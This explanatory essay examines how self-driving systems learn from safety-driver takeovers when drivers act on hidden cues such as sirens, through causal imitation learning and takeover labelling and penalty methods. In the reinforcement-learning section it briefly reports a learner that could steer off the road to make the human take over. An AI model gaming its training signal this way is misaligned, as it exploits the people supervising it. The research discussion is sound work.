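Suppose the fire engine turns onto another street one block before the junction, as the ambulance did in the original siren case. However long the replay runs, the simulated car crosses an empty junction. Later sensor data won't reveal the fire engine either, unless they show other cars pulling over or flashing lights reflected in a window. The replay correctly shows that the car would not have hit anything, but the driver couldn't have known that.

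If one siren in twenty brought a fire engine across the car's path, replays of twenty siren takeovers that ran long enough would classify one as needed and nineteen as unneeded. If a company concluded from those nineteen that its drivers were too nervous and told them to stop braking for sirens, it could expect a collision or near miss about once in every twenty sirens.

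## Working out what a system can learn when the driver knows more

Companies also use takeovers to train the next version of their software. The simplest method is direct imitation, which trains a system to reproduce the driver's recorded actions from the recorded observations. In the siren case, the system would be trained to brake at a clear junction, because the recorded observations don't include the siren.

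Robotics researchers have known about this problem for some time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who demonstrates a movement around an obstacle that the robot can't detect. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when there is no obstacle.

### The siren takeover as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for the siren takeover has four elements: the scene as the car records it, the ambulance with its siren, the driver's choice to brake or continue, and the outcome (whether the car hits anything).

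The recorded scene has arrows to the driver's choice, because she looks at the traffic light too, and to the outcome, because crossing on red is dangerous. Her choice also has an arrow to the outcome. The ambulance has arrows to her choice, because she hears the siren, and to the outcome, because the ambulance may cross the car's path.

The ambulance's two arrows make learning difficult because they connect the braking to the outcome through a path that the car doesn't record. The learning system receives only the scene and the driver's choice. In direct imitation, it gets no score for the outcome either, so it has to assume that the driver chose well and copy her.

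In the graph, a driver's preference for slow junctions would add another arrow into her choice. It would have no direct arrow to the outcome, because her preference does not affect whether an ambulance is coming.

### Ten thousand approaches to a junction

In a hypothetical example, a company has logs of 10,000 approaches to junctions that all look alike in the recorded data. A siren sounds in 200 of the approaches, and the driver brakes in 95% of those, or 190. She also brakes in 1% of the other 9,800, or 98. The logs therefore contain 288 takeovers with no visible cause, about two-thirds of which happened when a siren sounded.

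Because the approaches look the same, the system can learn only one thing about braking, which is how often it happens overall:

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.88%

This is the driver's average action given what the car recorded. It does not describe how she drives in any actual situation, because she nearly always brakes when she hears a siren and hardly ever brakes otherwise.

The table shows what different systems do with this average. The last column gives the share of approaches in which the system does the same as the driver.

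| Who is driving | Brakes with a siren (of 200) | Brakes without a siren (of 9,800) | Agreement with the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | 190 | 98 | – |
| A system that chooses the likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |
| A system that brakes at random 2.88% of the time | about 6 | about 282 | 94.4% |
| A system trained only on the takeover segments | 200 | 9,800 | 2.9% |

The system that chooses the most likely action never brakes, because continuing is always more likely. It misses every siren, yet it matches the driver's action more often than the other two systems do. The second system brakes at random, regardless of the sirens, but it brakes about 288 times, the same as the driver, so a company that compared only the totals would find a perfect match. The system trained only on takeover segments always brakes, much like the robot that makes a detour when nothing is in its way, because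 its training data has no examples of anyone continuing through the junction.

Some systems predict how hard to brake instead of choosing between braking and continuing. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² when she brakes, a system trained to minimise squared error will learn the mean over all 10,000 approaches, about 0.12 m/s². A passenger would hardly notice braking that gentle, and it would not stop the car for an ambulance.

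Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give another example of this averaging. An expert driver chooses her speed partly by the speed limit, but the training data leave the limit out. The learner learns an average of her speeds, which could be too fast for a winding road and slow enough on a motorway to cause a jam.

### Adding a proxy

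Suppose the car also records whether vehicles ahead are pulling over. They do so in 120 of the 200 approaches with a siren and in 98 of the approaches without one, perhaps to park. Whether they pull over is related to the driver's braking only through the siren.

Vehicles pull over in 218 approaches. The driver brakes in 95% of the 120 with a siren and 1% of the 98 without, or about 115 (53%) of the 218. Braking is now the most likely action whenever vehicles pull over, so the system brakes in all 218. When nobody pulls over, the driver brakes in 1.8% of cases, so the system continues.

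The system now brakes for 120 of the 200 sirens instead of none, but it also brakes 98 times without a siren. This is a large improvement in how it responds to ambulances, yet its agreement with the driver rises only from 97.1% to 97.2%. An engineer who looked only at that score could easily conclude that the new signal was not worth keeping.

The improvement is also fragile, because a small difference in how often people park can determine whether the system responds to any sirens at all. If vehicles had pulled over in 111 of the approaches without a siren instead of 98, the driver would have braked in slightly under half of the cases where someone pulled over, and the system would have gone back to never braking.

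### When imitation can match the driver

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) shows exactly when a learner can be sure of doing as well as an expert who knows more. Doing as well means that good and bad outcomes occur with the same probabilities as when the expert acts, even if the learner makes different choices in individual cases.

The test starts from the causal graph. The first step is to erase every arrow that leads out of the expert's action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must come from something other than the action's own effect, such as a shared cause. The next step is to look for a set of recorded variables that the learner can use when it acts, and that blocks all the remaining connections once their values are held fixed. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by copying how she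 acts given those variables. If not, the graph and the demonstrations cannot guarantee a match. The theorem is an "if and only if", so a cleverer imitation method that relies on the graph alone cannot overcome this limit.

The siren takeover fails this test because, after we erase the arrow from braking to the outcome, the ambulance still connects the two. Fixing the colour of the light and the positions of the visible cars does not block that connection. Neither does fixing whether vehicles pull over, because a siren can sound without anyone pulling over.

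A takeover that reflects only the driver's taste passes the test, provided the car records everything else that influences both her choice and the outcome. Her taste makes her brake, but it affects the outcome only through the braking. The system will copy her mix of slow and fast approaches and have the same collision risk she does.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers use. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always scores 1, but a learner that perfectly copies how she acts given the speeds and positions scores 0.5. If the tail light affected her choice but had no separate effect on the outcome, the learner could match her.

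Failing the test means that a match isn't guaranteed, though it may still be possible. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the data sometimes allow a match even when the graph alone does not. One way is to find a recorded variable that carries all of the action's effect on the outcome, and to choose a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as it has under the expert. Such a variable is hard to think of for the siren, because the log doesn't record the distance between the car and the ambulance either.

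The loss can also be small. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four small causal graphs. A learner that relied on the wrong variables had an average score that differed from the expert's by about 0.1% to 0.3%, compared with about 0.05% for a learner that used the right ones. The loss is likely to be larger with sirens than in a typical random model, since drivers brake for a siren because an ambulance can change the outcome.

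Sometimes the hidden cue matters only in certain conditions. In the speed-limit example, Jamshidi and colleagues point out that everyone drives slowly in heavy traffic whatever the limit is, so a learner can safely copy the expert there. A driver stuck in a stationary queue will likewise stay put whether or not she hears a siren. But they also prove that a learner can match the expert across all conditions only if it can match her in each one, so good imitation in queues does not make up for bad imitation at open junctions. Accounting for these conditions also makes the test much harder to compute, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

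### The car horn and the side camera

Whether a system passes the test can depend on a single camera. In Kumor and colleagues' car-horn example, a horn sounds when an odd number of the three positions around the car are occupied. The driver acts exactly when she hears it, so she always scores 1.

The learner also scores 1 with cameras facing all three ways. The horn is still hidden, but fixing the three positions blocks every route from the driver's action through the horn to the outcome.

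Suppose the learner has no side camera, and there is a vehicle in front and none behind. If the side is empty, one position is occupied, so the horn sounds and the driver acts. If the side is occupied, two positions are occupied, so the horn is silent and she does not act. The two cases are equally likely and the learner can't tell them apart, so it is right half the time whatever it does. The same is true of the other front and rear arrangements, so no policy can score better than 0.5 on average.

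Kumor and colleagues extended the test to cover sequences of decisions, which real driving involves. A learner can get an early action wrong and still match the expert if a later action removes all the effects of the mistake. For example, a car that fails to slow for a siren may still have room to stop when the fire engine comes into view. If it always has enough room, missing the siren doesn't affect whether there is a collision. But if the engine appears only when the car has reached the junction, the car can't stop in time.

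The system must also receive information before it has to act on it. A fire engine that appears in the sensor data eight seconds after a takeover may help a reviewer, but the planner could not have used it when the driver took over.

### Why more of the same data does not help

In a sample of 10,000 approaches, chance alone could easily put the measured braking rate between about 2.6% and 3.2%. With a million approaches, the range narrows to about 2.85% to 2.91%. The company then knows the average more precisely, but it still can't tell which approaches had a siren. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that even an infinite sample may not be enough to determine how well a policy would perform.

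More data would help if the approaches seemed alike only because the system had not yet learned to detect a difference between them. A pedestrian's glance may be faintly visible in the raw video, and a system might need many examples to pick it up. But silent video does not record the sound of a siren, so collecting more of it would not supply that cue.

Recording more variables does not always help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of their motorway example in which the hidden tail light no longer affects the outcome directly. The learner can use the speed of the car in front and, optionally, whether a car on the left is braking. The driver on the left brakes partly because of the tail light and partly because of the weather, which also affects the outcome but is not recorded.

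The learner that used only the front car's speed matched the expert almost perfectly. The gap between its distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. For the learner that also used the car on the left, the gap was 0.2937. The expert's speed did not depend on the weather, but the second learner's did, because it was linked to the speed of the left car, which brakes in bad weather. This dependence changed the outcomes.

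Testing the system on data it has not seen is the usual way to catch such a mistake, but it does not work if the test data come from the same conditions as the training data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports this problem in simulated robots. A four-legged robot had to learn to walk through a maze by imitating an expert that knew which way the robot was facing. The learner had a compass instead, and a hidden wind both pushed the robot and disturbed the compass.

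While the wind behaved as it had during the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as learners that ignored it, and sometimes better. When the researchers changed the wind, all four methods that used every recorded variable never reached the goal in either a medium or a large maze. In the medium maze, the best method that ignored the compass succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 88% for the expert. In the large maze, another method that ignored it succeeded in 59%, compared with 56% for the expert.

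The researchers gave these learners a causal graph that implied the compass was unsafe to use, and a company may not have such a graph. The advantage was also less clear in the hardest task, where a two-legged robot had to cross a large maze. The expert succeeded in only 7% of attempts and ordinary imitation in 5%, a difference within the margin of error.

The siren system that brakes when vehicles pull over has a similar weakness. It would do well on new logs from the same streets, but in a district where drivers pull over to park in 1,000 of every 10,000 approaches, it would brake needlessly about 1,000 times. The company can't fix this by removing the signal, as the researchers did with the compass, because the system would go back to missing every siren.

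### Using the recent past

What happens just before a driver acts sometimes reflects what she knew. If she has driven slowly for the last half minute on an open road, she may know that a school is about to let out. A learner that uses the recent past could pick this up, but the past also reflects things she did not know. Shao and colleagues, who illustrate this distinction with their example of airline prices, developed a method called DML-IL to separate the two. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls what the expert knows "privileged information" and what she does not know "confounding noise".

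Suppose it is also windy outside the school. A gust moves the car and disturbs the recorded steering for a second or two. A learner that uses the last second of driving can partly predict the current disturbance, because the same gust is still blowing. It will then learn the effect of the wind as if the driver had intended it.

DML-IL avoids this by starting from a part of the record before the present gust began. It learns to predict how the drive will continue from there to the present, then trains the imitating system on these predicted histories instead of the real ones. The older record contains no information about the present gust, so the wind's effects average out to zero, leaving the driver's average intended action given the history.

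The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the noise becomes unrelated to its earlier values after a fixed number of steps. Someone has to supply this number or an upper limit for it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the data generally cannot confirm it. The second is that the noise is added to the driver's intended action and averages zero. A gust that turns the wheel by a few degrees might fit this, but a disturbance that had more effect the harder the driver steered would not. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) proposes a related method in which a hidden factor can influence any number of consecutive actions.

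Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to travel at a changing target speed known only to the expert. They used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. DML-IL came closer to the expert's performance than the other methods they tried. In ticket pricing, ordinary imitation with or without the history did little better than acting at random. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well in ticket pricing as a method that ignored the expert's extra knowledge.

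None of these tests involved driving, and takeover logs would be a difficult case. The automation is in control before a takeover, so the history records its actions and hardly any of the driver's. The driver may have known about the school for half a minute without touching the pedals, and a siren that started two seconds ago may have left no trace in the history. If it left none, the average intended action given the history is still to brake 2.88% of the time, and DML-IL could at best recover that figure with the wind's effect removed.

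*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews training methods in which a teacher has more information than its student. Its general rule is that the extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own observations, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that exact imitation may be impossible if the student can't reconstruct the information. The student then needs more sensors or a response that works reasonably well without the missing fact.

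### Driving experiments with a better-informed expert

Experiments with human drivers can't easily measure how much hidden cues impair learning, because researchers can't make a safety driver forget what she hears. In a simulator, they can choose what the expert knows. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEAD* with CARLA, a simulator that many research groups use to test self-driving software.

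The usual expert in CARLA is a program that reads the position and speed of every road user directly from the simulator. It can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The student trained to imitate it has only cameras and lidar, so it has to learn from some braking whose cause its sensors can't detect.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that it ignored road users and traffic lights that the student's cameras could not show. The student was not told the speed limit and could see signs only some of the time, so the new expert drove no faster than the limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever was lower. It also braked near visible hazards, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room when turning across oncoming traffic.

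They then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Each student score is an average over three trained models.

| Test | Student of the original expert | Student of the restricted expert | Original expert | Restricted expert |
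|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | 22.5 | 34.1 | 73 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) | 83.6 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

On the long routes, the student improved by about half, even though its expert drove no better than before. The gain on the short routes was much smaller, partly because errors have less time to accumulate. These results are good evidence that an expert who drives well can be a poor teacher for a student with fewer sources of information.

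It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing hidden information. The restricted expert was also more cautious, and a student might do better by copying a cautious driver even if student and driver had the same view. On the long routes, the student still scored only 34 to its expert's 73. Nguyen and colleagues later raised the student's score to 62 with a redesigned network, more data and different sensors, so the expert's extra knowledge explains only part of the original gap. They attribute much of the remaining gap to small errors that build up until the car is in a situation the expert never demonstrated.

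The experiment does not include sirens, and its expert is a set of rules. Nguyen and colleagues say that whether the approach would work with human demonstrations or on real roads remains open. The closest real equivalent to the original expert is probably a safety driver who slows beside a stopped bus, but she only suspects that someone is behind it, while the CARLA expert has data showing whether anyone is there.

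In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) used a simple motorway simulator to test the expectation that a student will become less certain, and rely more on its teacher, when important information is missing. The teacher could see all the relevant vehicles. The student's view was noisy, and each vehicle disappeared from it at random 10%, 25% or 50% of the time. The student learned partly from its teacher and partly from a reward for driving well.

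Every method did worst when half the vehicles were missing. With weak, constant guidance from the teacher, the average score fell from 138 to 122 to 96 as the student's view got worse. Noise increased along with the share of missing vehicles, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Unlike the CARLA comparison, it also did not include a teacher with the student's limited view, so it can't measure how much the teacher's extra knowledge hurt the student's performance.

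The more relevant finding is that the student's measure of its own uncertainty failed to reflect missing vehicles. Haklidir trained five models to predict the student's next observation, and treated disagreement between their predictions as a sign that the student needed more help. With half the vehicles missing, the predictions soon matched, and the guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A missing vehicle appeared as zeros in both the models' inputs and the observations they had to predict, so they could predict correctly without any information about the vehicle. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness".

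These results are preliminary. Most methods had only one training run at each of the two milder levels and three at the most severe. Vehicles also vanished and reappeared independently at every step, whereas a real bus can hide a car for several seconds. But the reason for the failure does not depend on those details, and it also applies to the siren. Five models trained on silent recordings of clear junctions would all predict another clear junction, and their agreement would look like confidence that it was safe to continue.

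Haklidir instead suggests training the models to predict everything the teacher can see, but has not tested this. A simulator makes this possible because it stores the position of every vehicle. With a human teacher, someone would first have to record what she noticed, such as a siren.

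## Choosing takeovers to train on and labelling them

A company that wants to do better than direct imitation has to decide which takeovers to train on, which seconds of each log to label as bad driving, and what the car should have done in those seconds. All three decisions depend on the driver's reason for taking over, which the log may not contain.

### Acceptable until just before the takeover

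Most methods assume that the automation was driving acceptably as long as nobody took over, and unacceptably just before somebody did.

This assumption grew out of *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). An earlier method, DAgger, switched control between the human and the learner at random, which made it hard for people to drive normally. In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until the human judges that the car has left a "permitted set" of safe situations. The human then takes over, drives back to safety and returns control. Only the human's driving goes into the training set, so the seconds before the takeover get no label.

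Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The system trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The one trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the one trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that the test involved too little driving to establish a difference.

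The problem of hidden cues is already present in the paper's equations, where the human acts on the full situation but the learner receives only an observation of it. The training set pairs the human's action with that observation. The paper acknowledges that a human has "many channels of information" that the learner lacks. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because the driver only had to avoid parked cars and the learner received the distance to the nearest one in each lane.

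In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also labelled the driving outside takeovers. They extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They argued that training only on recoveries teaches a learner to get out of trouble but not to avoid it. Their method gives every action in every situation a score, where lower is better. Training pushes the score below a threshold for driving that the human allowed to continue, and above it for the last steps before a takeover. During the takeover, the human's action must score lower than any alternative.

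They compared the two methods on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to turn a corner. Their method needed 311 samples of human driving before the car stopped colliding, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger, but the car then steered much more smoothly.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) still treats the absence of a takeover as approval, but replaces the fixed rule with a probability. In its model, people tend to take over when they expect the machine's action to be worse than their own by enough to justify the effort of intervening. This is more realistic because it allows for a driver who lets a small fault pass or wrongly expects one. But the model assumes that the human and the machine have the same information, so it could explain a takeover prompted by a siren only as a random choice or as a mistaken belief that the car was about to misbehave at a clear junction.

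The siren case contradicts the second half of the assumption, that driving just before a takeover is bad. Here, the car was doing what other safety drivers accept at similar junctions every day. The label "bad" is fair in the sense that anyone who knew about the ambulance would have slowed down. But a system that receives only the car's observations can learn from it only that the car misjudged what it could detect, which is false. The first half, that driving the safety driver allows is good, can also fail, for example when a driver with the fan on high doesn't hear the siren and lets the car continue.

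An experiment by Spencer and colleagues suggests that contradictory labels limit how well a learner can perform. The expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it labelled some bad driving as good and some good driving as bad. The learner improved quickly at first and then plateaued. A safety driver who brakes at one clear junction in fifty would look just as inconsistent to a learner without a microphone, even if she heard a siren each time she braked.

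### Which takeovers to keep

One way to avoid false labels is to leave out takeovers with no visible cause. Zhou and colleagues automate this in DRARL, a method that uses takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve a planner.

Their program works backwards from the takeover. A prediction model, trained on the planner's past driving, generates 1,000 positions that a nearby road user might plausibly occupy one second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the program counts the movement as unusual. It treats the period from the first unusual movement to the takeover as the reason for the takeover. If no road user moved unusually, the program calls the takeover casual and discards it.

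To test this, the researchers took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as a casual takeover. The program correctly found no reason for a takeover in 2,221 of them (92.5%). It made only seven errors when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. But nobody had taken over in these frames, so the test measures only how often the program mistakes ordinary traffic for a reason to take over. The program cannot distinguish a bored driver from one who has heard a siren if the traffic around both is ordinary.

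The 20-metre rule may also exclude real causes. At 40 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a cyclist riding fast towards the junction could be well over 20 metres away when a careful driver brakes. Without the rule, false alarms are a problem because each log contains many frames. At the paper's rate of two frames per second, a five-second log has ten. If each frame had an independent 7.5% chance of a false alarm, more than half of such logs would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

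In the second, more revealing test, Zhou and colleagues simulated a road with rubbish that the car's perception system missed. Another program that could detect the rubbish acted as the human driver and stopped the car. DRARL found no reason for the takeover in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%), and Zhou and colleagues count all of these as successes because the planner was not at fault.

Excluding these takeovers is right for training the planner, which would otherwise learn to stop when its input shows an empty road. But the rubbish is a hidden cue, and the program gives takeovers caused by it the same label as those made on a driver's whim. A company that deletes everything with this label will lose most of the evidence that its cars can't detect rubbish, and its perception team won't know there is anything to fix.

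DRARL can also keep a siren takeover for the wrong reason. If a car ahead pulls over for the ambulance, DRARL may count that as the unusual movement and train the planner to deal with cars that pull over. The planner might get better at avoiding them, but the training would not include the ambulance.

When the cause is visible, choosing the right takeovers and starting moment works well. Zhou and colleagues recreated 200 takeovers in simulation, 100 of each of two kinds, trained on fewer than 5% of them and tested on all of them. In the table, a car passes if it neither collides nor gets stuck.

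| Training method | Cyclist or pedestrian rushes across | Another car overtakes and cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the raw logs | 55% passed, 45% collided | 58% passed, 42% collided |
| Starting the reason at a random moment | 49% passed, 12% collided, 39% got stuck | 50% passed, 35% collided, 15% got stuck |
| DRARL | 82% passed, none collided, 18% got stuck | 81% passed, 6% collided, 13% got stuck |

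DRARL's planner collided far less often than the one trained on raw logs, but it sometimes got stuck, which the other never did. Both tests involve a road user whose unusual movement is in the log, so the results are good evidence for handling visible causes but provide no evidence about sirens.

### Which seconds to label bad

Zhou and colleagues also tried fixed starting moments. Training that began at the moment of takeover hardly improved the planner, because the mistake had usually come earlier, but starting further back did not always help either. Other methods choose the period more simply. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes back one second, while Ren and colleagues go back six.

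| Method | Driving treated as bad | How the period is set |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | None | The method uses only the human's driving |
| Spencer and colleagues | The last 15 steps, about 3 metres for the model car | It matches how far ahead the car plans |
| Zhou and colleagues | From the first unusual movement to the takeover | The program looks for it in each log |
| Gao and colleagues | The last second | Fixed |
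| Ren and colleagues | The last six seconds | It matches the length of the planned path |

Suppose the siren became audible one second before the driver braked. A six-second window before the takeover would then include five seconds when she could not hear it and was content with how the car was driving. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 56 metres in that time. A one-second window would fit this takeover much better, but it would be too short for a driver who remembered the school and had been worrying about the car's speed since the previous corner. No fixed window can suit both takeovers, and the log does not record when the driver first had a reason to act.

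Ren and colleagues soften the label somewhat. Inside the window, they give the recorded path a tenth of its usual weight as an example to imitate. They also train a scoring program to rate that path lower than the alternatives on average, without specifying which of them is right.

Gao and colleagues use words instead, with a system that writes a short description of what to do and why, then drives accordingly. In the simulator, a rule-based expert takes over when the system fails to slow for a vehicle ahead, when a collision is less than a second away, or when the car is stuck in traffic. Because the triggering rule is known, a program can write the appropriate warning for the second before the takeover, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The researchers do not specify a braking or steering action for that second because the expert had not yet acted.

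In the first round of training, adding these warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. This gain is useful, but it depends on knowing the cause of every takeover, which somebody would have to supply when the driver is human. Even a correct reason could do harm if the system's sensors can't detect the cue. For example, training a system that has only a front camera to write "Stop, an ambulance is coming" at a junction that looks clear would teach it to report ambulances without evidence.

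Further rounds of training hardly increased the time to collision. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because the expert has information that the system's single front camera doesn't capture. They did not test this explanation, but it fits what Nguyen and colleagues found when they restricted the same kind of expert to information its student could detect.

### What the car should have done instead

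Drivers often correct a mistake later than they should. The path recorded in the seconds before a takeover consists of some automated driving followed by a possibly late correction, so Ren and colleagues look for a better one. They used 11,162 takeover segments from production cars in China. About 36% involved navigation (such as missing a turn), 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles.

For each moment, their program assembles 134 candidate paths. The deployed system's planner supplies 32, and three random variations of each bring the total to 128. The recorded path is one more, and the last five move the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. To do this, the program cuts that much time from the start of the recorded path and slides the rest back to the car's current position. If the result would require too sudden a change of speed or direction, the program uses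 a random variation of the recorded path instead.

The learned scorer then ranks the candidates using the same camera and lidar features as the planner. A candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores higher by a clear margin. In a sample of the training data, this happened about 34% of the time. Finally, the researchers retrain the planner on the revised paths.

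They tested the result on scenes reconstructed from takeover logs not used for training. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, including those for collisions with traffic, obstacles and kerbs.

| Situation | Deployed system | Direct imitation | Revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
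| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The revised paths succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed system and 37 more than direct imitation. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed system when another car cut in, as would be expected if some drivers had corrected late or needlessly. The timing of the corrections seems to matter a lot. In a separate comparison, success was about 75% with only the half-second shift, 76% with three shifts and 81% with all five.

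Moving a correction earlier makes sense if the car's sensors could already detect the cue at that earlier time. In one test scene, the deployed system brakes too gently and hits a pedestrian who walks into the car's path, while the retrained system brakes earlier and harder and stops. If a pedestrian has been in view for three seconds before the driver takes over, all five shifted corrections begin after the car could have detected the pedestrian.

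If a siren instead became audible one second before the driver braked, the half-second shift would have the car brake half a second after the sound starts, which is quick but possible for a machine. The one-second shift would have it brake just as the sound starts, and the other three would have it brake up to 1.5 seconds before the sound. No driver could have responded that early, and fitting a microphone would not make it a sensible lesson, because the recording would still be silent when the car was supposed to brake.

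The scorer might reject these paths, but it has no information about the siren. If it has learned from many ordinary drives that cars continue through clear junctions, it may score one of the planner's own paths highest, and the siren takeover then disappears from the training data, much as it does in DRARL. If it scores the earlier braking highest, the planner learns to brake at a clear junction even sooner than the driver did. Ren and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

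Their test would probably not detect the second error. The surrounding traffic moves as it did in the log, and a car that brakes for no reason at an empty junction hits nothing. The run counts as a success unless an automated check penalises needless braking.

### When the expert can see through vans

Researchers outside companies rarely have real takeover logs, so many use a simulated expert. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Lite, the CARLA expert that Nguyen and colleagues restricted in their experiment. *TakeAD* uses the original, unrestricted version, which sees everything in the simulation, while the system being trained has only cameras.

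The expert runs in the background and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the system's by more than a set amount. Training then has two stages. The system first learns to imitate the expert's actions, mixed with ordinary demonstrations. The researchers then treat each takeover as a preference between two actions, and train the system to make the expert's action more likely and the one it had chosen less likely.

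After several rounds, the driving score on short test routes rose from 61.82 to 71.39 out of 100, and the share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25% to 41%. After a single round, the two stages together did better than either alone. Before these gains, the system often failed in situations its cameras could show.

However, the expert can take over because of a pedestrian behind a van. The training pair then records braking as better than continuing, even though the van looks like any other. The preference stage makes this worse because it uses only takeovers. An uneventful drive past a van never produces a pair that favours continuing, so only the first stage can counteract the bias towards braking. Liu and colleagues limit this bias by using a very low learning rate in the second stage, but they do not measure how much needless braking remains.

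Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the original expert can drive safely with very small margins because it knows other vehicles' exact speeds. Such an expert may take over too late for a system with less certain information. An obvious experiment would be to try TakeAD with the restricted expert.

TakeAD has this problem with ordinary traffic lights. Liu and colleagues report that their system detects lights as objects but does not explicitly recognise whether they are red or green. It has trouble linking the signal to the action and tends to stay put after stopping. To work around this, they added a rule that presses the accelerator for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Even with more takeovers, the system stopped improving after the fourth round, which they attribute partly to the missing traffic-light information.

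### Penalising the car for each takeover

Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and receives a reward or penalty for the results. Researchers can penalise the system whenever the human takes over, without specifying what it should have done instead.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, explain why a penalty may be necessary. Their system learns from human corrections in a driving simulator. Without a penalty, it can come to rely on the human, for example by steering off the road so that the human has to take over.

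They first considered a fixed penalty of 1 for each takeover. But people react late, and by the time the human acts, the system may already be correcting its mistake. The fixed penalty would then punish the correction. Li and colleagues instead compare the system's action with the human's at the first moment of the takeover:

penalty = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two actions, each drawn as an arrow whose direction depends on steering and pedals. The penalty is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. This worked better than the fixed penalty in the paper's tests, and *HAIM-DRL* (2024) uses the same formula.

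The formula helps when the system reacts late, but not when the driver responds to a cue the system can't sense. When the siren sounds, the system is pressing the accelerator lightly on a straight road, and the driver brakes. Because the two actions are exactly opposite, the system gets the maximum penalty of 2, even though it was driving correctly given the information it had.

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also penalises only the first moment of a takeover, on the stated assumption that people intervene only when the system is behaving unfavourably. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover and weakens it for earlier steps, because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. This graded penalty suits a takeover prompted by a siren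 better than a uniform six-second label does. *Res-HIL* also penalises only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that penalties do not outweigh the reward for completing the task.

An example shows what a system learns from a takeover penalty when it can't detect what triggered the takeover. Suppose a driver takes over in one of every 50 approaches to junctions that look alike, always because of a siren. The system loses 100 points for each takeover and 1 point for each second of delay. If the car slows enough on its own, the driver doesn't need to take over, but slowing delays the car by three seconds.

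The system loses an average of 2 points per approach if it continues (a 100-point penalty for one takeover ÷ 50 approaches) and 3 points if it slows, so it learns to continue every time. If an engineer doubles the penalty to 200 points, the average loss from continuing rises to 4 points, and the system learns to slow at all 50 junctions. This adds 150 seconds of delay to prevent one takeover. No size of penalty makes the system slow only for the siren, because its sensors don't detect the siren.

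Penalising the system for each takeover could teach it to slow at every blind junction. That might be sensible for a car that can't hear, but the penalty depends on how often drivers take over, not on how dangerous the junction is. A nervous driver would make the system more cautious, and a driver who can't hear sirens over the fan would make it less cautious. If the driver takes over for a siren whatever the car does, the system can't avoid the penalty, which only adds noise to the training.

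*RLIF* (2023) goes furthest by deriving the whole reward from the human's decisions about when to intervene. As Korkmaz and Bıyık describe it, the system gets a negative reward at a takeover and zero at all other times. Delay then carries no penalty of its own, so in the example above the system would always do better by slowing, until impatient drivers started taking over because of the delay. Relying on the driver helps in tasks where nobody can write down a good reward, but it leaves nothing to offset a penalty whose cause the system can't detect.

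### Noise to remove or evidence to keep

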